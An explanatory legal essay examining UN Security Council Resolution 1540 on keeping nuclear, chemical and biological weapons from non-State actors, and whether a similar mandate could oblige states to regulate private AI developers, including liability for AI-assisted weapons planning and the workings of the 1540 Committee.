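# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a Model for Obliging States to Police Private AI Developers

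## Why the Security Council ordered states to control private actors

The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 by fifteen votes to none. The resolution obliges every state to use its own law to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-State actors, meaning any person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. Terrorists were the main worry, but the definition also covers an ordinary company that transports chemical weapons without its government's permission, as the international lawyers Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst pointed out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004).

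Resolution 1540 is relevant to artificial intelligence because private companies build most of the strongest AI systems, and no authority above the states controls those companies. The Council could in principle issue a similar order requiring every state to control the private AI developers in its jurisdiction, but no such "AI mandate" exists. Whether one could work depends a good deal on how Resolution 1540 came about and how states responded to it.

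### What the Council can order

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour and the agreement of all five permanent members, so any one of them can veto a draft that the other fourteen support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on coercive measures, so a permanent member can veto those in its own case.

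Most UN resolutions are only recommendations, but the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. If it finds one, it may order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers armed force. Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed in advance to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the UN had 191 members and the Council had 15, so 176 states were bound by decisions they had no vote on.

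Article 41 of the UN Charter does not include ordering states to write laws among its examples of measures the Council can take, but Ahlström reads the list as open-ended in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that, under Article 103, a binding Council decision prevails over a state's other treaty obligations.

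For more than fifty years the Council used these powers against particular dangers. Even the war crimes tribunals it set up for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda responded to specific conflicts. That changed on 28 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 required all states to take measures against terrorism in general. Resolution 1540 was the second decision of this kind. Lawyers call them legislative resolutions, and many governments doubted that a body of fifteen states should pass them.

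### The gap that governments saw

Three treaties already covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. Conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the NPT. The treaties also did little to control individuals because, as Ahlström explains, governments had drafted them to stop weapons from spreading between states. The chemical convention is a partial exception, since it obliges each party to criminalise private acquisition and use. The biological convention has a less detailed clause with the same purpose, and the NPT has nothing comparable.

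Alongside the treaties, groups of supplier countries had agreed on lists of sensitive goods and common rules for exporting them. These arrangements were informal, so members could revise them quickly, but few states belonged. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst counted 40 states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, fewer than 40 in the group for missile technology and just over 30 in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items. A buyer could look for a factory or port in a country outside these groups.

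Attacks in the 1990s had shown what private people could do with such goods. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, nearly completed its own plant for making the nerve agent sarin between late 1993 and the end of 1994. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, published by Japan's Ministry of Justice, members of the sect vaporised sarin from a car in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they pierced bags of it with umbrella tips on three Tokyo subway lines, killing 13 passengers and injuring more than 5,800. No government had supplied the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to criminalise private use, did not enter into force until two years later.

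The other case governments had in mind was that of a seller, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme. He had built a purchasing network to equip the programme, then used it to sell nuclear technology for profit. Daniel Salisbury recounts the case in *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for RUSI, the London defence institute. Iran and North Korea were early customers. Khan agreed to supply Libya with an entire enrichment plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts, and also provided a weapon design. A factory in Malaysia machined many of the parts, and the network shipped them through Dubai. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities had five containers of these parts unloaded from a German-flagged ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto.

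Khan's business was only partly private, since it drew on the technology of a state programme as well as on commercial suppliers. Lawyers have disagreed about whether it fits the resolution's definition of a non-State actor. Ahlström thinks it does. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a history of the drafting, Datan (2005) finds it unclear, because Pakistan's lines of authority were deliberately blurred so that the state could deny involvement.

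Aum and Khan alone would not have moved the Council. Ahlström writes that proliferation to private groups was not on the international agenda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, despite the Tokyo attack. By April 2004 most Council members spoke of a gap in the law as an agreed fact. In the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the British representative cites the Tokyo attack, the anthrax letters of 2001 and Osama bin Laden's remark that obtaining nuclear weapons was a duty.

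Pakistan's representative, Munir Akram, disagreed at the same meeting. He argued that existing treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation, that terrorists would find nuclear weapons very hard to acquire, and that the threat was perhaps real but not imminent. He had a point about nuclear weapons, since even Libya, which had money to spend, left much of Khan's equipment in its packing crates. His argument is weaker for chemical weapons, which a sect had already made and used. The treaties also could not close the gap left by states such as Pakistan, which was outside the NPT and intended to stay there.

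### From a speech to a vote

The United States first tried a looser arrangement. On 31 May 2003, in Krakow, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which willing countries would search ships, aircraft and vehicles carrying suspect cargo. Eleven countries had joined by September. They relied on their existing legal powers, and the initiative gave them no way to make other countries outlaw trafficking.

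In *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, delivered on 23 September 2003, Bush (2003) therefore also asked the Council for a resolution. He wanted all UN members to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders, and these demands became the core of Resolution 1540. Britain had been working on a related idea and had suggested to its European partners early that year that the Council set up a committee on proliferation, modelled on the one that followed Resolution 1373.

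American and British officials discussed the first versions between themselves and then brought in the other three permanent members. Datan dates the first draft among the five to October 2003. The talks were formally limited to them until March 2004, though copies leaked freely to other governments and to campaigners. Between 16 and 19 December, the words "Acting under Chapter VII" appeared at the head of two paragraphs, and by January they covered the whole operative text. The December drafts also called on states to "interdict" shipments where necessary, which would have lent the Council's authority to the Proliferation Security Initiative. China objected to the word and was the last of the five to agree to the text, doing so only after the word was removed from the 24 March draft.

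Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland, which would all have to obey the resolution, requested an open debate. This was unusual for a draft resolution, and on 22 April more than a quarter of the UN's membership asked to speak. Many feared that the reference to Chapter VII would be used to justify force. Brazil and Algeria suggested that the Council could omit it, since Article 25 already makes decisions binding. Spain wanted to keep it so that nobody could doubt that the text was legally binding, and Britain gave an assurance that any enforcement would need a new decision. The sponsors kept Chapter VII but conceded other points, adding a second reference to disarmament and extending the monitoring committee's life from six months to two years.

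Six days later all fifteen members, including Pakistan, voted in favour. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Akram said three revisions had met Pakistan's main concerns. The American representative said the advantage over a treaty was that all states now had a duty to have adequate controls, not only those that had signed a particular agreement.

The process took seven months. Negotiators in the General Assembly took seven years to finish a treaty on nuclear terrorism, in April 2005, and states then still had to sign and ratify it. Much of the Council's speed came from excluding most states from the negotiations until the text was nearly done. Datan suspected that the lingering distrust had more to do with that procedure than with the resolution's content.

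### What the case has to do with AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A developer trains the model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. The total computation this takes is called training compute. Lawmakers often use it as a threshold for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

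Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them and generally keep the weights on computers they control. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter such an open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

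If some future AI models could do catastrophic harm, they would pose a problem similar to the one the Security Council faced in 2004. Private actors hold the capability, it crosses borders easily, and a strict law in one country does little if a developer can work from another. But AI companies are lawful businesses that many governments want to succeed, whereas hardly any government in 2004 wanted terrorists to have nerve gas.

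One response to the problem is to say that nothing short of a world authority will do. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them cannot rely on one another's promises, because whoever keeps a promise first may simply hand the other side an advantage. Put AI developers in that position. Each one that holds back loses ground to those that carry on, so voluntary restraint breaks down. A government can restrain the developers on its own territory, but governments face each other in the same way, and the cautious ones lose industry and perhaps military strength to the rest. On this view only a central authority above the states could control dangerous developers. (Hobbes himself did not go on to call for a world sovereign.)

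Developers may well need someone with the power to compel them, but that does not mean one authority must compel them all. States already have police, courts and licensing offices, and almost every laboratory and data centre is on some state's territory. Resolution 1540 is a test of whether each state can be made to control the private actors on its own territory. In the debate of 22 April, the French representative said that the Council could not take the measures in the states' place, but could decide that they had to take them. If that is enough, rules agreed among states can reach firms and individuals without a world government.

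The Security Council is the closest thing states have to a Hobbesian sovereign that can compel them, but it is weak. The Charter provided for armed forces at the Council's disposal, an arrangement that Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call a dead letter. Each of the five permanent members can also veto any measure against itself. Resolution 1540 did not change this. A state that ignored it would face no automatic penalty, only the possibility of a further Council decision, subject to the same veto.

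## What the resolution requires, and what it covers when AI helps make a weapon

The UN Security Council's four-page *Resolution 1540 (2004)* has a preamble explaining the Council's reasons, twelve numbered paragraphs of instructions, and a footnote defining three terms. The opening verb of each numbered paragraph shows how much choice a government has. A paragraph that begins with "Decides" binds every UN member, while "Calls upon" normally introduces a request that a state can decline without breaking international law.

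### Commands and requests

Paragraph 1 bars states themselves from giving any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The Council did not list what counts as support, so money, materials, training and a safe place to work all seem to be covered.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-State actor to do the same seven things. The laws must also cover anyone who attempts them, takes part as an accomplice, assists or provides finance. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" adds emphasis without limiting the prohibition, which also covers a dealer who sells purely for profit. The paragraph specifies no penalties. It also does not say what a person must have known or intended in order to be guilty, so each state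 decides that under its own criminal law.

Prosecutors can charge a person only under a national statute, not under Resolution 1540 itself. If a state's parliament never passed such a statute, the state is in breach of its duty and the person may go free.

Paragraph 3, which is about goods and knowledge, requires states to set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". Under 3(a), a state must account for these items and secure them wherever people produce, use, store or transport them, so that somebody notices if any go missing. Under 3(b), it must protect them physically. Paragraph 3(c) covers border controls and police work against trafficking and brokering (a broker arranges a sale without necessarily handling the goods). Paragraph 3(d), the longest, covers exports, goods in transit, the financing and transport of shipments, and checks on the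 final user, and it requires criminal or civil penalties for violations. Such laws could have stopped Khan's centrifuge parts in Malaysia or Dubai.

Paragraph 4 sets up the 1540 Committee, which reports to the Council on how states carry out the resolution. The Council decided to create the Committee, but in the same paragraph it only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months. Governments therefore had a firm duty to pass the laws and a much weaker one to tell the Committee about them. In Resolution 2325 of December 2016, the Council was still calling on states that had not yet reported to do so (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)*, 2016).

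Under paragraph 5, nobody may interpret the resolution in a way that conflicts with or alters states' rights and obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, or that changes the role of the two bodies that check compliance with the chemical and nuclear treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency. For example, a party to the NPT keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy, however strictly it polices private buyers. Binding Council decisions ordinarily prevail over other treaties, so the Council was giving up that priority here.

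The remaining paragraphs impose no new duties. In paragraph 6 the Council "recognizes the utility" of control lists, which are official lists of goods and technology that need a licence, and calls upon states to develop them "when necessary". In paragraph 7 it invites states with the means to help those that lack the laws, experience or money. In paragraphs 8 to 10 it asks states to strengthen the treaties, inform industry and the public of their obligations, and cooperate against trafficking. In paragraph 11 it says it will monitor progress and may take further decisions. Paragraph 12, the usual closing formula, keeps the subject on the Council's agenda.

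### What "appropriate effective" leaves to each state

Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" laws, and paragraph 3 uses the same words for the controls it requires. "Appropriate" lets a state choose its means, but "effective" rules out a statute that nobody enforces. The Council set no test for either word and gave no court or agency the power to rule on them, so each government is the first judge of its own laws.

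When the Security Council debated Resolution 1540 in December 2016, New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, said it was neither sensible nor realistic to put the same administrative burdens on Tuvalu or Nauru as on France or the United Kingdom. Resolution 2325, adopted that day, urges the 1540 Committee to consider how far each state can manufacture and export related materials. A small island without a chemical industry may need little more than a criminal statute and a customs officer who knows whom to contact, while a large exporter needs a licensing office that employs scientists.

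The drawback is that national laws are inconsistent. James Min, a vice-president of the logistics company DHL, told the same meeting that export laws differed from country to country and that uniform rules would make it easier for companies to comply. An AI company with customers in many countries would have the same complaint. And a state that sincerely thinks a light law is appropriate may still attract people looking for one.

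### Three definitions in a footnote

The definitions apply "for the purpose of this resolution only", but they decide most of what the resolution can do about AI.

Whether somebody is a non-State actor depends on whether they have a state's authority for the particular activity, so the same person can be one in some activities and not in others. A scientist at a government laboratory who takes a culture home to sell is acting as a non-State actor, while a private firm making vaccines under a government contract is not. Being properly registered, paying taxes and even supplying the army do not give an AI company authority to help a customer make a weapon. The company can therefore be a non-State actor under the resolution, though it breaks the laws that states are required to pass only if it also does one of the things the resolution says they must prohibit.

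The resolution defines means of delivery as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can deliver one of the weapons and are "specially designed for such use". An ordinary commercial drone may well be able to carry a chemical or biological agent, but it falls outside the definition because it wasn't designed for that. Governments have known about this problem since at least the 2016 debate, when Venezuela's representative warned that drones could disperse such agents and that the Islamic State group was already flying them. Kim Won-soo, then the UN's disarmament chief, suggested that the Committee hold a meeting on technologies that people could adapt as means of delivery.

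The resolution's definition of "means of delivery" is hard to apply to adapted equipment. If a group rebuilds a farm drone specifically to spread a pathogen, a court might accept that the finished machine is specially designed for that use, but the shop still sold an ordinary farm drone. Aum Shinrikyo's methods would not have met the definition, because the vehicle it used at Matsumoto carried people and its punctured plastic bags were not unmanned systems.

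This gap is less serious than it looks, because spreading a biological agent is "use" of a biological weapon whatever device the attacker chooses, and the laws under paragraph 2 must forbid it. A drone can also come under the controls of paragraph 3 as a related material if it appears on a relevant list. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group, lists some unmanned aircraft. But the resolution does not require any control on the sale of small, unlisted drones.

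Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology" that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. "Could be used" is broad enough to include items with ordinary uses, such as pumps and fermenters. Without the requirement that items also be covered or listed, states would have to license much of what the chemical industry sells.

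States are legally bound to control the items on their lists, but the Council has only asked them to write the lists. A state with no list must still control what the treaties and arrangements cover. The footnote does not settle which arrangements are "relevant", or whether a supplier group's list counts for a state that never joined the group. In 2016 the Council again used "calls upon", this time to address states that had not yet started a list.

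### A group, a helper, a company and a publisher

In October 2024, representatives of five disarmament agencies discussed new technology alongside the General Assembly. One worry, according to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), was that chatbots might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for weapons. In the Security Council, the UAE Mission to the UN has raised the risk of non-State actors misusing AI to acquire or develop such weapons.

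Suppose a private group wants to make a biological weapon and pays for access to a commercial AI model to help with planning. When the company's safeguards block it, the group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. A biologist outside the group who knows its plans checks the answers for mistakes. Suppose also that the country has all the laws that Resolution 1540 requires and no others.

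The group's guilt depends on how far it has got, whether or not it used AI. Planning is not one of the seven acts in paragraph 2. The closest prohibitions are on developing a weapon and on attempting any of the seven acts. Many legal systems distinguish an attempt from mere preparation, and typing questions into a chatbot could easily count as preparation. A prosecutor would reply that working out a design is part of developing a weapon. But the footnote on related materials lists "design" and "development" separately, so the defence could argue that a ban on developing does not cover designing. Once the group tries to buy a pathogen or begins laboratory work, the doubt largely disappears, because it is then attempting to acquire or develop a weapon.

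A state that wants to arrest the group at the planning stage therefore needs a law against conspiracy or preparation. The resolution permits such laws, and a government could reasonably argue that an effective system must have them, but paragraph 2 does not list them.

The clearest case is the biologist, who assists the group by knowingly correcting its plan and probably also participates as an accomplice. The same goes for a friend who pays for the subscription knowing its purpose, or a programmer who removes a model's safeguards at the group's request. But if the law does not yet treat the group's planning as an offence, a court may hesitate to convict somebody of assisting it.

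The company that sold access also assisted the group, in the everyday sense that its product helped. Whether it did so in the legal sense depends on what it knew, and the Council left that to each state. Most criminal courts would be unlikely to convict a company that had no idea what its customer was doing. But if an employee reads an alert about the group's requests, understands them and leaves the account open, the company is much closer to the biologist's position.

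A company that would have noticed the misuse if it had looked falls between these cases. Paragraph 2 does not clearly oblige states to punish carelessness, and no other paragraph spells out a duty to look. A state can comply with every paragraph without making AI companies test their models for dangerous knowledge, find out who their customers are or report suspicious conversations. The nearest provision, paragraph 8(d), asks states to inform industry of its existing obligations but does not add any.

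Shipping companies show what such duties might involve. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes how DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists and audits its own procedures. An AI company could check its customers' names in the same way. Conversations would be harder to check, because they have no equivalent of a cargo manifest and the same question about a pathogen may come from a medical student or someone planning a murder.

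The publisher of the open-weight model is the hardest to reach. It has no user account to close and may never learn that the group exists. Releasing a general-purpose model is not making or transferring a weapon, and without knowledge of the plot the publisher is unlikely to be an accomplice. But if somebody trained a model on weapons material and released it in the hope that a terrorist would use it, a court could treat that as assistance, though it might require proof that a particular plot followed.

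Paragraph 1 would matter for the government only if it had itself supported the group, for instance by giving the group time on a public supercomputer. Failing to regulate a private AI company is not obviously "support".

### Whether weights and advice count as technology

Paragraph 2 mostly does not cover the company or the publisher, because it depends on what people do and, in most legal systems, on what they know. Under paragraph 3, however, if model weights are "related materials", a state must control them even when everyone who handles them is innocent.

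The footnote includes "technology" without defining it. Supplier groups generally use the word for specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether it comes as documents or as help from an expert. The resolution does not limit it to paper or to objects that pass through customs. In American law, for example, *15 C.F.R. Part 730* counts an oral briefing that releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, along with sending non-public data abroad electronically.

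On this approach, some AI advice could qualify. If a human consultant would need a licence to explain a certain production method to a foreign customer, the same explanation should arguably be controlled when a model generates it, because the information and the danger are the same. But the advice must relate to a listed item, and control systems commonly exempt information that is already public, which would exclude much of what a chatbot can repeat from textbooks. It is also unclear who the exporter is. The company may not know that its model has produced the explanation, and the customer who obtained it may be the person the law is supposed to stop.

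Model weights are a harder case because they contain no instructions that an inspector could read, even if the model will write such instructions on request. A capable model plainly "could be used" to help design a weapon, so it would meet that part of the definition. But it would also have to be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or be on a national control list. Like a university library, a general-purpose model does not meet that requirement merely because it contains a lot of biological knowledge.

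A state could, however, put certain model weights on its own control list. The duties in paragraph 3 would then seem to apply to them in that state, without a new decision by the Council. Its government would have to see that companies kept track of the files and protected them from theft, and would have to license their export. The state could also require a licence to publish the weights of an open-weight model, but a licence would achieve very little once the weights were public. One state's list presumably does not bind other states, since otherwise any government could impose duties on all the others by changing its own regulations.

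The Council's later resolutions do not change this much. In paragraph 13 of Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, it encourages states, "as appropriate", to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information that could be used for the weapons. An intangible transfer is one without a physical object, such as an email, a download or a lesson. The better reading is that paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already covers listed technology in any form, while the 2016 paragraph extends to information beyond the lists. Most AI advice would be unlisted information of this kind, which states have no firm duty to control. The 2016 paragraph could also be read as evidence that the original duty did not cover intangible transfers, since otherwise the Council would not have needed to encourage states to control them.

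In Resolution 2325 the Council also calls upon states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" and requests the Committee to take note of them, but the resolution does not mention artificial intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*, the Council repeated the call in Resolution 2663, which it adopted unanimously on 30 November 2022. In the preamble to Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council recognises a need to keep "technical assistance" from terrorists. That phrase would describe an AI model's advice rather well, but the passage is about nuclear terrorism and creates no obligation.

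National law can go further than any of these texts. The American rules restrict US persons anywhere in the world from providing services or support that may contribute to the spread of such weapons. A rule about services avoids the question of whether a set of numbers is technology. Another state could decide that a similar rule is an appropriate and effective way to carry out the resolution.

### Proposals to extend the resolution to AI

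Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to widen Resolution 1540 to expressly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. She accepts that an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon already counts as a means of delivery. Her main legal argument is that dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, appears to fall outside the resolution because all its provisions concern things whose specific purpose is to spread weapons.

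That is right about means of delivery, where the definition includes "specially designed", but wrong about related materials, where the test is whether something "could be used" for a weapon. Export control mainly deals with dual-use goods, and the preamble's warning against using peaceful purposes as a cover for proliferation presupposes them. AI models are mostly not covered because they are not on the control lists, and changing the lists would be much easier than changing the resolution.

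Punzi also suggests that AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction. She partly means that AI could make the familiar weapons technically easier to build, which is a real concern and close to the resolution's purpose. But she also includes generative AI that spreads propaganda and undermines democracy, citing a consultancy's ranking of the top risks of 2023. Political deception can do great damage, but controls on stored materials and cargo are poorly suited to preventing it. Governments would also disagree about which speech counted as a weapon, and some would welcome an international duty to suppress their opponents' material.

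Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, concentrates on "AI-enabled weapons", such as autonomous drones and cyber tools, rather than on AI that helps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. She argues that AI improves delivery systems but is not itself a means of delivery. She also excludes it from related materials, which she says have always meant things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. She concludes that the resolution cannot cover AI without substantial amendment.

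Nicolini's point about means of delivery is sound for a model on its own, though a complete unmanned system containing AI could still qualify. Her point about related materials goes too far. The footnote lists technology alongside materials and equipment, and she herself includes technological expertise when she describes what the resolution covers. States have not treated AI systems as related materials, but they can change their lists and habits.

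Nicolini's example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that may have selected and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without a human operator. A UN panel reported the incident in 2021, and its account remains contested. Nicolini correctly notes that the incident fell outside Resolution 1540, but the reason is that no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon was involved. The same drone controlled by a human pilot would also have fallen outside the resolution. The case may support a new rule on autonomous weapons, but it does not reveal a gap in a resolution about other kinds of weapon.

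Nicolini suggests that the Council could either amend Resolution 1540 or adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. The amendment would add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms and cyber tools to the resolution's definitions, and create new duties to legislate and to report on private AI development that bears on national security. The separate resolution would regulate dual-use software, control access to cloud computing for training and create international oversight of private developers. She thinks an amendment would avoid the political difficulties of drafting a new resolution, although technologically advanced states would probably resist it and it might stretch the original purpose too far. A new resolution would fit the technology better but could take years.

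The difference in difficulty is smaller than she suggests. To change Resolution 1540, the Council would have to pass another resolution, which would need the same nine votes and could meet the same vetoes. Members have blocked even modest changes. In 2016 McCully complained that some had prevented the Council from endorsing a proposal for the Committee to offer states help unprompted, apparently because this might intrude on their sovereignty. The United Nations reported in *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) that the British and American representatives were disappointed that a member they did not name had blocked measures to strengthen the Committee's work.

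If the amendment made "machine-learning algorithms" related materials without further limits, paragraph 3 would also require every state to account for them, protect them physically and check them at the border, even though the same algorithms sort email and recommend films. A workable definition would have to identify particular models by what they can do, and neither Punzi nor Nicolini drafts one.

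Smaller changes would do more against the plot described above. States could make it a crime to prepare such a weapon and require AI companies to act on clear warnings, both of which Resolution 1540 already allows. Supplier groups could list models that give serious help with controlled methods. The Council could make its encouragement on intangible transfers binding. These measures would address AI as a route to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but would not cover models that are dangerous in other ways.

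The UN has begun discussing the subject but has not yet proposed new obligations. In September 2025 its disarmament office helped launch a project called 1540 TechHorizon with British universities, and in June 2026 participants discussed AI, intangible transfers and the sale of capabilities as online services. The next formal occasion to consider the resolution's wording is a comprehensive review due before December 2027, and preparations for it were under way by spring 2026.

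## How the 1540 Committee monitors and helps states

The 1540 Committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council and no inspectors of its own. It relies mainly on each country's government for information about what that country has done. The Group of Experts does most of the reading and analysis. It has up to nine specialists, whom the UN Secretary-General appoints in consultation with the Committee. A separate support unit in the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, organises training and workshops.

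In 2004 the Council let the Committee call on outside expertise "as appropriate". It formalized the Group of Experts only in 2011, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Group could then have up to eight members, and the Council raised the limit to nine in 2012 because the workload had grown.

### From a national report to a comprehensive review

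A state begins by sending the Committee a report on the measures it has taken or plans to take. The experts enter these measures in a standard table, the matrix, which they have used since 2005. They can add other official information, such as what the government has told international organisations. The Committee shares the draft with the state, which may comment and add information. Once both agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it. The Committee's online guide, *1540 Matrices*, describes this as the normal procedure.

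The matrix follows the paragraphs of the resolution. Under paragraph 2, it has a row for each forbidden act, such as making, possessing or financing a weapon, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts note which law forbids the act and which provision punishes it. Under paragraph 3, the matrix has fields for reliability checks on staff who handle dangerous biological materials, a national licensing authority and controls on intangible transfers. It also has a field for a "catch-all" clause, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials have warned, that the buyer may want it for a weapon. Such a clause could matter for AI models, which are mostly not on control lists.

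In many fields the experts enter one of three marks or leave a blank:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The state has taken a relevant step, or has cited a specific law or practice as evidence of one |
| ? | The measures cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
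| Blank | The experts have too little information for an X or a question mark |

An X in a state's matrix does not mean that the state has met its obligation. A law that has never been enforced can get the same mark as one that prosecutors apply every month. A blank does not prove that a law is missing, since the government may not have reported it. The Committee says the matrices are for organising assistance and dialogue, not for measuring compliance.

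The Committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including the ten elected members, who have no veto in the Council itself. It handles much of its business in writing through a "no-objection" procedure, in which a proposal is sent to all members and passes unless one objects before the deadline.

Every few years the Committee conducts a comprehensive review, and the experts add up the entries in all the matrices for it. According to the 1540 Committee's *Working Group Meetings*, they presented their analysis to a Committee working group in March 2016, starting at the global and regional levels. Members planned to continue the discussion in Madrid that May, and the Council adopted Resolution 2325 in December.

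The totals are useful for spotting regions where few states have controls on brokers, for example, but less useful for measuring progress. The number of Xs may rise because parliaments have passed new laws or because governments have reported old ones for the first time. The Committee also changed the template in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

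An AI mandate could use the same method to record whether each state licenses the export of model weights or requires developers to test their models. But a matrix would not show whether a particular company had run the tests properly, or at all, and the government filling in the report might not know.

### Limits on the experts

Even if a matrix has worrying blanks, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach the state unprompted, the Stimson Center notes, and they may not directly suggest how it should best carry out the resolution. A government can ask for help during the routine exchange over its draft matrix, but it has to make the request itself. The proposal that New Zealand's foreign minister saw blocked in 2016 would have loosened this rule.

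Visits also depend on the state. In its report to the Council, the 1540 Committee (2011) wrote of country visits "at the invitation of States", so a government with something to hide need not invite anyone. Some governments have gone further and asked for a peer review, in which officials from several countries examine one another's measures. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held one in Dushanbe in August 2017.

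The experts do not rank risks either. The Stimson Center reports that the Committee has no systematic method for assessing risks and in principle gives every part of the resolution equal weight. States therefore tend to start with what they already care about or can most easily get help for. Non-governmental organisations partly make up for this by suggesting priorities and drafting model laws.

Avoiding a ranking makes diplomatic sense, because any serious list of risks would soon become a list of countries. It would be a larger handicap for AI, because a few countries host nearly all the companies that train frontier models, and a monitoring body ought to spend most of its time on them. If it could not name those countries as priorities, it might give as much attention to a country with no large data centre.

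Council members also disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, explains that the Group's proposals must pass the no-objection procedure. The United States wants less supervision of the Group, while Russia wants the Committee to direct it strictly. In November 2025 Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to expand the Group's activities beyond its mandate. The United States complained that one member, which it did not name, had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

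Russia's general position is defensible because states accepted a committee of diplomats with some technical help, and they might be less open with a group of independent assessors. However, an expert who attends a workshop at the organizers' invitation does not seem to infringe any state's sovereignty.

### How long the Committee may exist

The Council has renewed the Committee's original two-year mandate six times.

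| Resolution | Adopted | Mandate runs to |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 | April 2004 | April 2006 |
| 1673 | April 2006 | April 2008 |
| 1810 | April 2008 | April 2011 |
| 1977 | April 2011 | April 2021 |
| 2572 | April 2021 | February 2022 |
| 2622 | February 2022 | November 2022 |
| 2663 | November 2022 | November 2032 |

The Committee's mandate needs renewing, but the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date. The two short extensions gave the Committee time to finish a comprehensive review that the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed.

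A ten-year mandate protects the Committee from a hostile permanent member that wants to close it early, because the Council would have to pass another resolution, which any of the other four permanent members could veto. But that member can still hinder the Committee's daily work by objecting to a trip, a document or the choice of a chair.

### Matching requests with offers

The Committee acts as a go-between for the voluntary help that paragraph 7 invites, and does not finance large projects itself.

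A government that wants help describes what it needs and what related help it has already received. It can send the request as a formal diplomatic note or include it in a national report or action plan, according to guidance from UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute. The Committee and its experts then look for a state or organisation whose offer fits, using also what they have learned from action plans and country visits. The donor decides whether to go ahead, and the two sides arrange the details.

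A precise request has a better chance of being met, because a donor can work out the cost of training twenty customs officers to recognise certain chemicals, but not the cost of "better border security". Money is another obstacle. UNODA reports that at a meeting it called on 3 March 2026 to discuss joint projects, UN bodies and regional coordinators talked about sharing costs because donors' budgets were tight and competition for funding was growing.

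It is hard to establish how often a request leads to real help, partly because a "match" can mean anything from an expression of interest to a new law in force. Some requests certainly go unanswered for a time. In February 2026, officials met in Washington to map the pending requests from Latin America and the Caribbean. A month later, several Council members listed limited access to technical assistance among the main obstacles for developing countries.

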